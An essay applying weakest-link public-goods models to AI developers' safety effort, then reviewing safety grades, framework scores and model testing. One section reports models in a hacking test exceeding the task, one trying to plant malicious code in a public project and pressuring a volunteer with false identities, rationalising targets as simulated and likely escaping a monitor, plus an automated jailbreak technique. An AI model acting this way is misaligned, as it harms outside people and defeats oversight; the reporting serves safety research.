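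Public goods usually suffer from free riding, where people leave the work to others and enjoy the result. Hirshleifer argued in 1983 that the harm from free riding depends on how individual contributions combine. Donations to a lifeboat fund add up. When several laboratories race to find a vaccine, only the best effort may matter, which he called the best-shot rule. An island's sea wall is a weakest-link public good because it is only as good as its lowest stretch.

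Hirshleifer found that people provide too little under all three rules, but that the shortfall is worst under the best-shot rule and much milder under the weakest-link rule. Under the best-shot rule, each laboratory is tempted to wait for another to develop a vaccine, since one good vaccine makes every other laboratory's work unnecessary. A family that neglects its stretch of wall, the weakest-link case, floods its own fields along with everyone else's. He thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, because a community's survival may then depend on each person doing their duty and nobody can leave it to someone else.

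Every AI developer would share in a catastrophe, so each has its own reason to be careful. That makes a weakest-link structure almost reassuring, but only if the developers want roughly the same level of protection.

### Two developers choose how careful to be

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, built a model of programmers and administrators whose efforts keep a computer system running. Two parties choose efforts x₁ and x₂. Under the weakest-link rule, the system works with probability P(min(x₁, x₂)), which rises with the smaller effort, though each further unit helps less than the one before. Party i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of its own effort, so its expected payoff is

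P(min(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢ · xᵢ.

In the AI version of the model, the parties are two developers, effort is care, and the system "works" if no catastrophe happens. Suppose that P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so the chance of a catastrophe is e^(−x), which is 100% with no care, 37% with one unit, 14% with two and 5% with three. Each unit of care has a cost of 1 for either developer. A careful developer values avoiding a catastrophe at 20, and a careless one at 4.

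If the outcome depended on the careful developer alone, it would add care until the benefit of a little more only just covered the cost. Extra care is worth 20e^(−x) per unit and costs 1, so the developer would stop at e^(−x) = 1/20, which takes about 3.0 units of care and leaves a 5% chance of failure. By the same reasoning, the careless developer would stop at e^(−x) = 1/4, with about 1.4 units of care and a 25% chance of failure.

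Now suppose the smaller effort decides the outcome for both developers. If the careless developer provides 1.4 units, the careful one gains nothing by providing more, because the minimum stays at 1.4. It doesn't want to provide less either, since at that point each unit is worth 5 to it and costs 1, so it matches the careless developer. The careless developer would also match any level below 1.4, but it will not provide more than 1.4 whatever the careful one does.

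Any common level of care between 0 and 1.4 is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. This includes zero, because if one developer takes no care, failure is certain and the other's care would be wasted. Both developers prefer the highest level, so Varian considers it the natural outcome. He adds that if one party moves first and the other can see its choice, the highest level is the only equilibrium. The chance of failure is then 25%, the same as the careless developer would have chosen by itself. In general, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of protection for everyone.

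The two developers could do better together. One more unit of care from both costs 2 and is worth 24e^(−x) to the pair, so their combined payoff is highest when the chance of failure, e^(−x), is 2/24, or 8.3%. This is above the careful developer's preferred 5% because the combined payoff also counts the cost of care to the other developer, which values the result less.

The gap between 25% and 8.3% arises entirely because the developers value safety differently. If each valued it at 12, their total benefit would still be 24, but each would choose a failure chance of 1/12, or 8.3%, without any agreement, and that is also the best level for them jointly. Varian shows that this holds for any number of identical parties, so Hirshleifer's optimism is justified in that case. When the parties differ, a weak link can do more damage than a free rider. If safety depended on the sum of the developers'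 care, the careful developer would provide all of it and the careless one none, but the chance of failure would be only 5%.

When developers value safety differently, adding more of them increases the risk of failure, because each newcomer may value it least. A third developer that valued safety at 2 would raise the chance of failure in the best equilibrium to 50%.

A developer can also be the weakest link because care is expensive for it. One that values safety at 20 but pays 5 for each unit, perhaps because it has few safety researchers and must build every tool from scratch, also stops at a 25% chance of failure. An observer who sees only the weak protection cannot tell whether the developer is unwilling or unable to do better, but the right target differs between the two cases. With an unable developer, the combined benefit is 40 and a joint unit costs 6, so the best joint level is a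 15% chance of failure. Holding that developer to 8.3%, the target for an unwilling one, would cost the pair more than the extra safety is worth to them.

### Paying the weakest party

A careful developer that cannot protect itself by taking more care can still subsidise the careless developer's care. If it pays half the cost, each unit of care costs the careless developer 0.5, so the careless developer adds care until 4e^(−x) = 0.5. The chance of failure drops from 25% to 12.5%. The careful developer now pays for 2.1 units of its own care and half of the careless developer's, but its payoff still rises by about 0.77. The careless developer gains about 0.85.

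The careful developer gains most by paying almost exactly half of the careless developer's costs. To bring the chance of failure down to 8.3%, it would have to pay two thirds of those costs, and its own gain would shrink to 0.58. A self-interested careful developer would therefore pay for a good part of the improvement but stop short of the joint optimum.

In this model the payment has to depend on the care taken. An unconditional cash gift changes nothing, because care beyond 1.4 units still costs the careless developer more than it is worth to them. Cash can work if, as other economists assume, people who become richer want more of most things, including protection. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) traces this idea through Vicary (1990) and Vicary and Sandler (2002). If the parties' preferences differ enough, a gift can raise the weakest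 party's contribution so much that everyone gains, including the giver. The case for giving is stronger if the recipient can provide protection more cheaply than the giver. Vicary and Sandler also studied gifts in kind, which in the AI industry might mean sharing safety tools with careless developers.

A cheaper safety method would have the same effect as the subsidy. If the careless developer found a method that gave the same protection at half the cost, it would choose a 12.5% chance of failure without a subsidy. This supports letting developers choose their own methods, whether or not their failures are independent. But the method must cost less for the same level of protection. Approving a method that costs less because it protects less would not bring this benefit.

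Caparrós and Finus ask whether countries, which correspond to AI developers here, would join an agreement to set their efforts jointly. Their examples include money laundering, migration policy and the protection of species that live in several countries. In their model, each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the efforts that maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

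Identical parties gain nothing from an agreement, since they already choose the right level. An agreement could help when the parties differ, but it fails without payments between them. In the two-developer example, the careless developer would leave because it would get 1.61 outside the agreement and only 1.18 inside it. The agreement becomes stable if the careful developer pays the careless one at least 0.43, which the joint gain of 1.80 more than covers.

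| | Chance of failure | Careful developer's payoff | Careless developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments, best equilibrium | 25% | 13.61 | 1.61 |
| Careful developer pays half of the other's costs | 12.5% | 14.38 | 2.46 |
| Joint optimum without payments | 8.3% | 15.85 | 1.18 |
| Joint optimum with the gain split equally | 8.3% | 14.52 | 2.52 |

Caparrós and Finus conclude that, with well-designed payments, differences between the parties can help an agreement, and even an agreement that includes everyone can be stable. In these models, agreements tend to stay small when contributions add up, as with cuts in greenhouse gases, because a country that leaves can benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. A party that leaves a weakest-link agreement also reduces its own protection.

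The careless developer in the example ends up better off because it is careless, so the payments give any developer that could pass for careless a reason to do so. The model rules out this pretence by assuming that everyone knows everyone else's benefits and costs. It also assumes that members of the agreement deliver the care they promised, which in AI would require somebody to check.

### If extra care still counts a little

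Few real dangers follow the strict minimum. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, study a milder "weaker-link" rule, under which low contributions matter most but higher ones still help. They combine the contributions g₁ to gₙ into a common level G with the formula

G = (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + … + gₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ is a negative number. The closer ρ is to zero, the more the higher contributions count, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, G approaches the smallest contribution. With ρ = −1, contributions of 2 and 4 give a level of 1.33. Doubling the larger one raises the level to 1.6, and doubling the smaller one raises it to 2.

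Under the weaker-link rule, the careful party's extra effort is no longer wasted. Cornes and Hartley find that, on fairly ordinary assumptions, this rule has a single equilibrium rather than a range of them. But as the rule approaches the strict minimum, that equilibrium settles below the best equilibrium under the strict minimum, which Hirshleifer and Varian expected it to approach. The level it settles at falls further as more people join.

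The reason is that free riding returns. Under the strict rule, a party that cuts its effort below the others' lowers the common level by the full amount of the cut. Under a rule that only approximates the minimum, a small cut by one of n equal parties lowers the common level by only about 1/n as much, because the others' efforts partly make up for it. Each party therefore loses only a fraction of the benefit when it cuts its effort. In one of Cornes and Hartley's examples, people divide their income between private spending and protection, with equal weight on both. In the best equilibrium under the strict rule, everyone contributes half their income. As the weaker-link rule approaches the strict one, contributions approach a third of income each for two people and an eleventh each for ten.

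In the same limit, the careful and the careless developer face a 30% chance of failure, the sum of the 5% and the 25% that they would choose alone, compared with 25% under the strict rule. The difference is small because the careless developer's own preference still accounts for most of the risk. For two equal developers who each value safety at 12, though, the chance of failure doubles from 8.3% to 16.7%. Hirshleifer's favorable result for communities of equals is fragile because it depends on each member believing that nobody else's effort can replace any part of its own.

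### Making the careless developer pay for damage

Governments could also make developers strictly liable, so that whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Varian shows that strict liability is not enough when the outcome depends on the smaller effort. Suppose the careless developer must fully compensate the careful one after a failure. The careful developer then receives 20 whether or not a catastrophe happens, so it has no reason to pay for care. If it provides none, the minimum is zero and failure is certain, however much the careless developer wants to avoid paying damages.

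A negligence rule works better. A court sets a standard of due care, which is the amount of effort it expects from each party. After a failure, a party pays the other's losses only if it fell short of the standard. Varian proves that if the court sets the standard at the joint optimum, each party's best response is to meet it when the other does. Both have a reason to be careful, because neither can count on compensation from a rival that met the standard. Other equilibria remain, but the standard gives the parties an obvious level to aim for.

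In the example, the standard would be the 2.5 units of care that bring the chance of failure to 8.3%. A careless developer that meets it has a payoff of 1.18. If it fell just short, it would face an 8.3% chance of owing 20, and its payoff would drop below zero. A smaller penalty, anything above about 2.2, would still make it comply, because compliance frees it from the whole penalty. That matters if a company's assets would not cover the full damage. But the penalty works only if someone survives to sue and a court remains to collect. For a catastrophe that leaves neither, a regulator would have to enforce the standard before any failure.

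The rule also needs a court that can measure care, which is harder when developers use different safety methods. Suppose the careless developer uses an unusual method with a 25% chance of failure and persuades the court that it is as good as the standard. The developer then escapes liability and ends up 0.43 better off than if it had really complied. The chance of failure returns to 25%, the same as without the rule. If all developers use one method, a court can check how thoroughly each has applied it, but if they use several, it must first decide how much protection each method gives. A careless developer can benefit from confusion on that point.

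### What developers do not know about each other

In Varian's model, each party knows what the other wants. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) instead assumes that each party knows only its own cost of contributing. Even the best equilibrium then leaves all the parties worse off than they could be.

In an extreme case of one of their examples, two parties contribute nothing because neither knows the other's cost. Each party's cost per unit is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the first small amount of protection is worth 1 per unit to both. If they knew each other's costs, they could settle on the level that suits the party with the higher cost, and both would contribute something. A party's extra effort helps only if the other contributes at least as much, which happens only if the other's cost is lower. A party with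 a cost of 0.3 has a 30% chance of being paired with a party whose cost is lower, so its first small amount of effort would bring an expected benefit of 0.3 per unit, equal to its cost. The expected benefit equals the cost in the same way for every possible cost, and it falls below the cost as protection increases because each further unit is worth less.

Communication can fix this, but only if the parties share enough detail. Barbieri and Malueg find that when the parties can announce their exact costs, telling the truth is an equilibrium, and they do as well as if they had known one another's costs from the start. When they can only signal that their situation is broadly favourable or unfavourable, they cannot all be expected to be sincere. In AI, detailed safety test results would be the closest equivalent to an exact announcement. A company's general assurance that it takes safety seriously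 is more like the vague signal, and other companies have little reason to believe it.

### What people do in the laboratory

Theory doesn't determine which equilibrium people will reach, so economists have run experiments to find out. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three of Hirshleifer's rules. When people contributed one after another and could see earlier choices, the results strongly confirmed the theory, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule. When they chose at the same time, they made only part of the progress that the theory allows.

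The result changed sharply when the groups grew. In the best-known experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had students choose an effort from 1 to 7. In dollars, each student earned

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. The students could not talk, and after each round they normally learned only the lowest effort in their group.

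The students all had the same costs and benefits, so by Varian's reasoning they should have reached the highest effort, 7, and stayed there. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that in groups of 14 to 16, efforts were widely scattered at first but fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of students had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% were choosing 7. When effort cost $0.10 again, 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds. Among students who stayed in the same pairs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the pairs changed every round, efforts drifted without a clear trend.

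The payoffs explain much of this. Suppose a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 earns $0.60 more than choosing 1 if all the others choose 7, and $0.60 less if even one does not, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, the student needs to be just over 50% sure of one person, but in a group of 15, if the others decide independently, the student needs to be about 95% sure of each of the fourteen. Crawford adds that a single lapse ends a large group's success. Once one person drops to a low effort, everyone who stayed high earns less than that person, and those who learn from their payoffs will follow.

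Myung and Romero found in *Designing Experiments with Computational Testbeds* that as the cost of effort rises, groups converge on lower effort and get there faster. In theory, a moderate change in cost should make no difference, because any level of effort that everyone shares remains an equilibrium as long as a unit of effort costs less than it returns when everyone provides it. But a higher cost makes it riskier to trust others to provide effort. As the cost rose, average earnings fell and then rose again, so people can earn more when effort is so expensive that they quickly abandon it than when it is moderately expensive.

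Groups also do worse when they don't know how much effort is enough. In an experiment at the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics, students in groups of ten each received 20 tokens, which they could contribute to prevent a loss of €15 per person. In the weakest-link version, every student had to contribute at least a threshold amount. In the other version, the group's total had to reach ten times that threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens, while others knew only that it was between 14 and 16, or between 10 and 20. Before the decisive round, the students exchanged non-binding pledges and proposals. The table shows the average chance of preventing the loss for each set of groups.

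| Threshold per person | Everyone must reach it | The total must reach ten times it |
|---|---|---|
| 15, known in advance | 90% | 60% |
| Somewhere from 14 to 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Somewhere from 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

When everyone knew the threshold, the weakest-link groups did very well, and 99% of their members contributed at least 15 tokens. Under the widest uncertainty, average contributions were almost unchanged, but 5% of members contributed nothing and about 12% contributed something less than 15. Because every member had to reach the threshold, these few low contributors were enough to make their groups fail. Uncertainty had no significant effect in groups whose contributions were added together, where generous members could make up for stingy ones. Pledges helped a good deal. In an earlier round without them, only 30% of the weakest-link groups that knew the threshold succeeded,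 and the average chance of success under the widest uncertainty was 2%.

Nobody knows how much protection would prevent an AI catastrophe, so developers' situation is closer to the bottom row than to the top one. A published minimum level of protection for every developer could serve as the known threshold, even if it were not exactly the right level, because it would tell each developer what to expect of the others. Such a level is harder to define and to observe when developers use different methods. Five companies that all run the same tests can each tell whether the others have kept up, but if each relies on something different, a company that wants to do its share may not know how much is required. This difficulty would exist even if every company were sincere. However, this is an inference from games played for a few euros, and a company with a safety staff can study its competitors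 for months.

### Where the model fits AI developers and where it fails

The model fits AI best in its description of self-interest. A developer's managers don't need to be altruists to want some protection, because a catastrophe would destroy what they own and probably much of what they care about. The leading developers are also few, watch each other, and face the same competitors year after year. In those respects they are more like the students in fixed pairs than the strangers in a group of fifteen. This gives some reason to hope that talks among them could raise the level of care, though a group of five or ten companies is still larger than a pair.

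The model fits poorly in assuming a strict minimum, because any developer can lower the total risk by lowering its own. Suppose the careful and the careless developer have the same benefits and costs as before, but each one's care reduces only its own risk, the risks are independent, and a catastrophe happens if either fails. In the best equilibrium, the careful developer runs a risk of 6.8% and the careless one 26.8%, for a total of 32%. The careful developer takes a little less care than it would alone, because its care is wasted if the other fails anyway, but it doesn't come close to matching its rival's 25%. The prediction that careful parties will lower their care to the level of the worst therefore depends on the strict minimum, though a developer may still have commercial reasons to match a competitor's lower safeguards.

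The argument for paying the weakest party still holds after this change, because more care by the careless developer still buys the largest reduction in risk. The argument is also stronger than before. If the careful developer again pays half of the careless one's costs, the total risk falls from 32% to 18%, and the careful developer gains about 1.5, twice as much as under the strict minimum.

Varian's model understates how far competing developers fall short of what would suit them jointly, because it treats the cost of care as money and effort. For an AI company, much of the cost is time, and a company that spends three months on extra tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. One company's loss is then the other's gain. Suppose half of each developer's cost of care is business lost to the other. Each still counts the full cost when it decides, so the best equilibrium under the strict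 minimum stays at a 25% chance of failure. But if both took more care together, neither would lose business to the other, so a joint unit of care would cost the pair 1 instead of 2. The best joint level would then be a 4.2% chance of failure instead of 8.3%.

A race for a large prize is worse still. The students in the laboratory had no reason to undercut a group that had reached the highest effort, because anyone who did so earned less. Once they trusted each other, they could keep effort high without enforcement. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, a team can gain by being slightly less careful than its rivals, so an agreement would need inspection and penalties even if every team believed that the others meant to keep it.

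Finally, the model's 20 and 4 measure how much the developers value avoiding a catastrophe, but AI developers disagree mainly about how dangerous their systems are. Suppose a developer values avoiding a catastrophe at 20, like the careful one, but believes that the chance of one without any care is 20% instead of 100%. It then sees extra care as only a fifth as useful, so it stops at 1.4 units, the same as a developer that values avoiding a catastrophe at 4. It believes it has reduced the risk to 5%, when the real figure is 25%. An outsider couldn't tell from the two developers' conduct which one cares less about a catastrophe and which one underestimates the risk.

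The remedies differ, however. If the optimistic developer is wrong, both developers actually value safety at 20, and the best joint level is a 5% chance of failure. Good evidence about the danger would lead the optimistic developer to that level without any payment or penalty, because it already thinks it is running that risk. A subsidy would still make it more careful, but it would see an agreement or standard set at 5% as a demand for protection it doesn't need. It may also sincerely describe its weaker method as a different way of being equally safe.

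## How far apart are AI developers in their safety practice?

The careless developer in the examples ran several times the risk of the careful one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether real developers differ that much, because they can read what companies publish and test released models but can't observe any developer's chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Expert grades for nine companies

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asks independent experts to grade the leading AI companies on safety. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give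 each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them within each area and then across the six. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for three of the areas.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Has a published framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
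| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | F | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No | No |

The grade for risk assessment covers work companies have already done, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders test them before release. The top three companies document such tests in some detail. The reviewers found little to assess at the four companies that got an F. Even the leaders had large gaps. None had run a controlled experiment on whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety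 tests.

The grade for safety frameworks covers written policy. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not published a framework, yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud avoided an F, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. xAI has a framework but did only slightly better, because the document does not establish who has the authority to act when a model crosses a danger threshold. The reviewers also criticised the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause development.

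The companies are closest together in existential safety, which concerns their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The best grade is a D+, and the reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies. One reviewer warned that companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. If that is right, the industry may be more like the example with five equal developers than the one with a clear outlier. But the grades don't measure probabilities, so the risks from a company graded D+ and one graded F could still differ tenfold.

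### What twelve companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examines written policy much more closely. Researchers at SaferAI, a research nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it covers the criterion moderately well, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". The researchers grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas and weighted individual criteria by importance.

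Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The leaders were much closer to Cohere's score than to 100%. Stelling and colleagues consider low scores natural in such a young field, but they calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
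|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Assigning responsibility and oversight | 20% | 49% | 75% |

None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on having a process to find kinds of danger not yet listed. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Their measures against losing control of an AI system were mostly plans for further research. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

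The gap between 34% and 54% is evidence that companies have different strengths. Meta, for instance, did best at describing how a catastrophe might unfold but scored only 15% for responsibility and oversight. Each company could improve by borrowing from the others, which is a benefit that supporters of methodological diversity hope for. The weakest frameworks don't show this pattern. If they were merely different, they should have done well in some area, but Cohere scored 12% or less in every area, and the coding company Magic scored 14% or less.

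This comparison could be unfair to a company whose safety methods are not among the 65 criteria, because those methods would earn nothing, however well they worked. Stelling and colleagues allowed for some differences in method. For example, a company can earn full marks by having outsiders run rigorous tests instead of running them itself.

### Can the scores identify the least careful developer?

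The SaferAI ranking included only companies with a framework, so Cohere's last place does not mean it is the least careful developer. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish frameworks but had not done so. DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise.

Rankings also depend on what the graders count. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, 21% to 20%, but far lower in the Future of Life Institute's index. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only explicit commitments, of which Meta made more, while other rankings also count work such as safety research and the reports companies publish about their models.

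A company's published framework also does not show whether the company has broken its commitments or done more than it promised. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of a company that broke them. Its draft framework set specific limits on dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those limits, and the final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them. The company also released Grok 4 without the test results it had committed to share.

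The index looks beyond commitments, but it depends heavily on disclosure. One of its six areas, information sharing, includes indicators for whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that does not answer the survey loses credit on that indicator and leaves reviewers with less evidence for others. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. The missing survey was not the only reason, since the reviewers also criticised xAI's testing and the use of Grok to make sexual images of real people. Alibaba Cloud did not answer either, but it scored almost the same as Z.ai, which did.

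The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Silence is still some evidence of poor practice, because a company with good test results has a reason to publish them. It is weaker evidence about companies in China, where safety practice depends more on government rules and less on public promises. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to those rules to reduce bias against those companies.

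Companies appear to differ less in the area the institute calls current harms, which includes safety benchmarks and the record of real incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have overall scores less than half of OpenAI's, but each received a C- in this area, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D-. However, several reviewers thought that benchmark scores understate real risk, and one considered passing these tests basic functionality.

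Even perfectly accurate grades for safety practice would not show which developer poses the most risk, and so sets the floor on total risk, because risk also depends on what a developer can build. A top-ranked company can pose more risk than a low-ranked one if it is far more likely to build a dangerous system. The grades do show which companies have given outsiders little reason to trust them, so they are a sensible guide to where a regulator should look first.

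### Testing different developers' models

Testing several developers' models on the same tasks provides evidence that does not depend on what the companies choose to disclose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how models behave and how well their safeguards resist attack. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems available at the time.

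AISI also discovered by accident how badly a model from the top-ranked company could behave. In July 2026, its staff ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models went beyond the task in ten runs and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions staff counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

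The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous uses. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports misbehaviour in nine of the model's 43 runs in total. After similar incidents in its own testing, Anthropic argued that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack, and that the safeguards on its public products would add a layer of defence.

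*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the behaviour was an isolated case. It measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside its task.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
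| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Each company had one model that never did this and another that did it often, so a single grade for a company can hide large differences between its models. Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's rate rose from 0% to 7%, then 32%, over three successive models. Anthropic's fell sharply after Mythos 5, but its later models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real setting. All the models ran without their misuse filters, so the figures describe the models' own behaviour and not the full protection around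 them.

The investigation also found a weakness that could defeat both training and monitoring. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on poor evidence, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. When Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person, the model continued the attack in every run they observed, although it usually acknowledged the harm when they asked about it separately. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, training had failed to prevent similar conduct, and a monitor that reviews models' activity afterwards would probably have missed it, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. When failures are correlated in this way, two layers of protection are less useful than they appear.

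These findings don't show that Anthropic is less careful than Mistral or DeepSeek, since the eight models came only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders know about these failures partly because the two companies let AISI switch off their filters and read their models' full reasoning. A company that refused such access would have fewer recorded failures, however its models behaved. The findings do show that a company with the best grade in the industry can still have a model that commits serious misconduct. The reviewers gave that grade before the incident.

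### How many months behind are the lower-ranked developers?

A weak safety method matters more as the models it protects become more capable. In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as leading models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Also in July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, still trailed the best American models.

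In November, Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). AISI's figures suggest a slightly closer race, even though Amodei had some reason to present it as close, since he was explaining why a six-week delay hurts Anthropic. Neither estimate covers Mistral, the lowest-ranked company in the index.

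The safety gap and the capability gap are very different in size. Z.ai and DeepSeek received an F for risk assessment, but on hacking tasks they are only months behind companies with a C+. xAI ranks seventh for safety, but it is an American company, so by Amodei's account it may be even closer to the leaders in capability.

The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first half of 2026, companies developed models that they judged too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. One was Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks for them. If the gap of four to seven months also applies to restricted models, a follower would match that ability by about January 2027. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If a follower released a model comparable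 to Mythos in the same way, users could remove its safeguards, and the company could not recall the copies.

These estimates are rough. A model that matches the leaders at hacking may trail them in other dangerous abilities, such as biology or automating AI research. Comparing release dates also leaves out the time companies spend using their models internally before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use. The lead may therefore be longer than the gap between release dates, and the first dangerous failure could occur inside a leading company before any follower has a comparable system.

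A lag delays the danger from a careless follower but doesn't remove it. Suppose a company that can build a dangerous system has a hazard of 0.1% a month if it is careful and 1% a month if it is careless. If the careful company gains that ability six months before the careless one, it creates a risk of only 0.6% during those six months. Over two years, the total risk from both companies is 18.5%, most of it from the careless one. A one-year lag would reduce the two-year total to 13.4%, and with no lag it would be 23.2%.

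The lead could help more if careful developers used it to build defences or to find safety methods that the followers would adopt. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that they have enough time. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, the followers will be able to build dangerous systems well before anyone has a reliable safety method to offer them.

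## Does approving of many methods give careless AI developers cover?

The argument about cover starts from the fact that, until somebody has a reliable safety method, developers must choose among methods of uncertain value. Nobody can yet measure well how much a method lowers the risk of a catastrophe, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a method is worse than others or just different. This makes it hard for researchers who have praised variety to object when a developer announces that it does things its own way. The developer can then pick the cheapest approach that sounds respectable and keep it without challenge.

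### Can outsiders tell a different method from a worse one?

Anthropic accepts that nobody can yet say which methods will be enough. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, the company writes that it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which protections the model will then need. Earlier versions listed the controls required at each level of danger. Anthropic now calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. For example, if a model could help someone with a basic science education make a known biological weapon, its developer should argue that neither using the model nor stealing it would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic suggests some things this argument will probably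 need, such as restrictions that users can't easily get around, but leaves the details open.

The company acknowledges that this leaves flexibility in "how safety is achieved and argued for", and that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. It wants third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, ideally regulators who apply similar standards of evidence in different countries. Until such regulators exist, auditors or standards bodies would do this.

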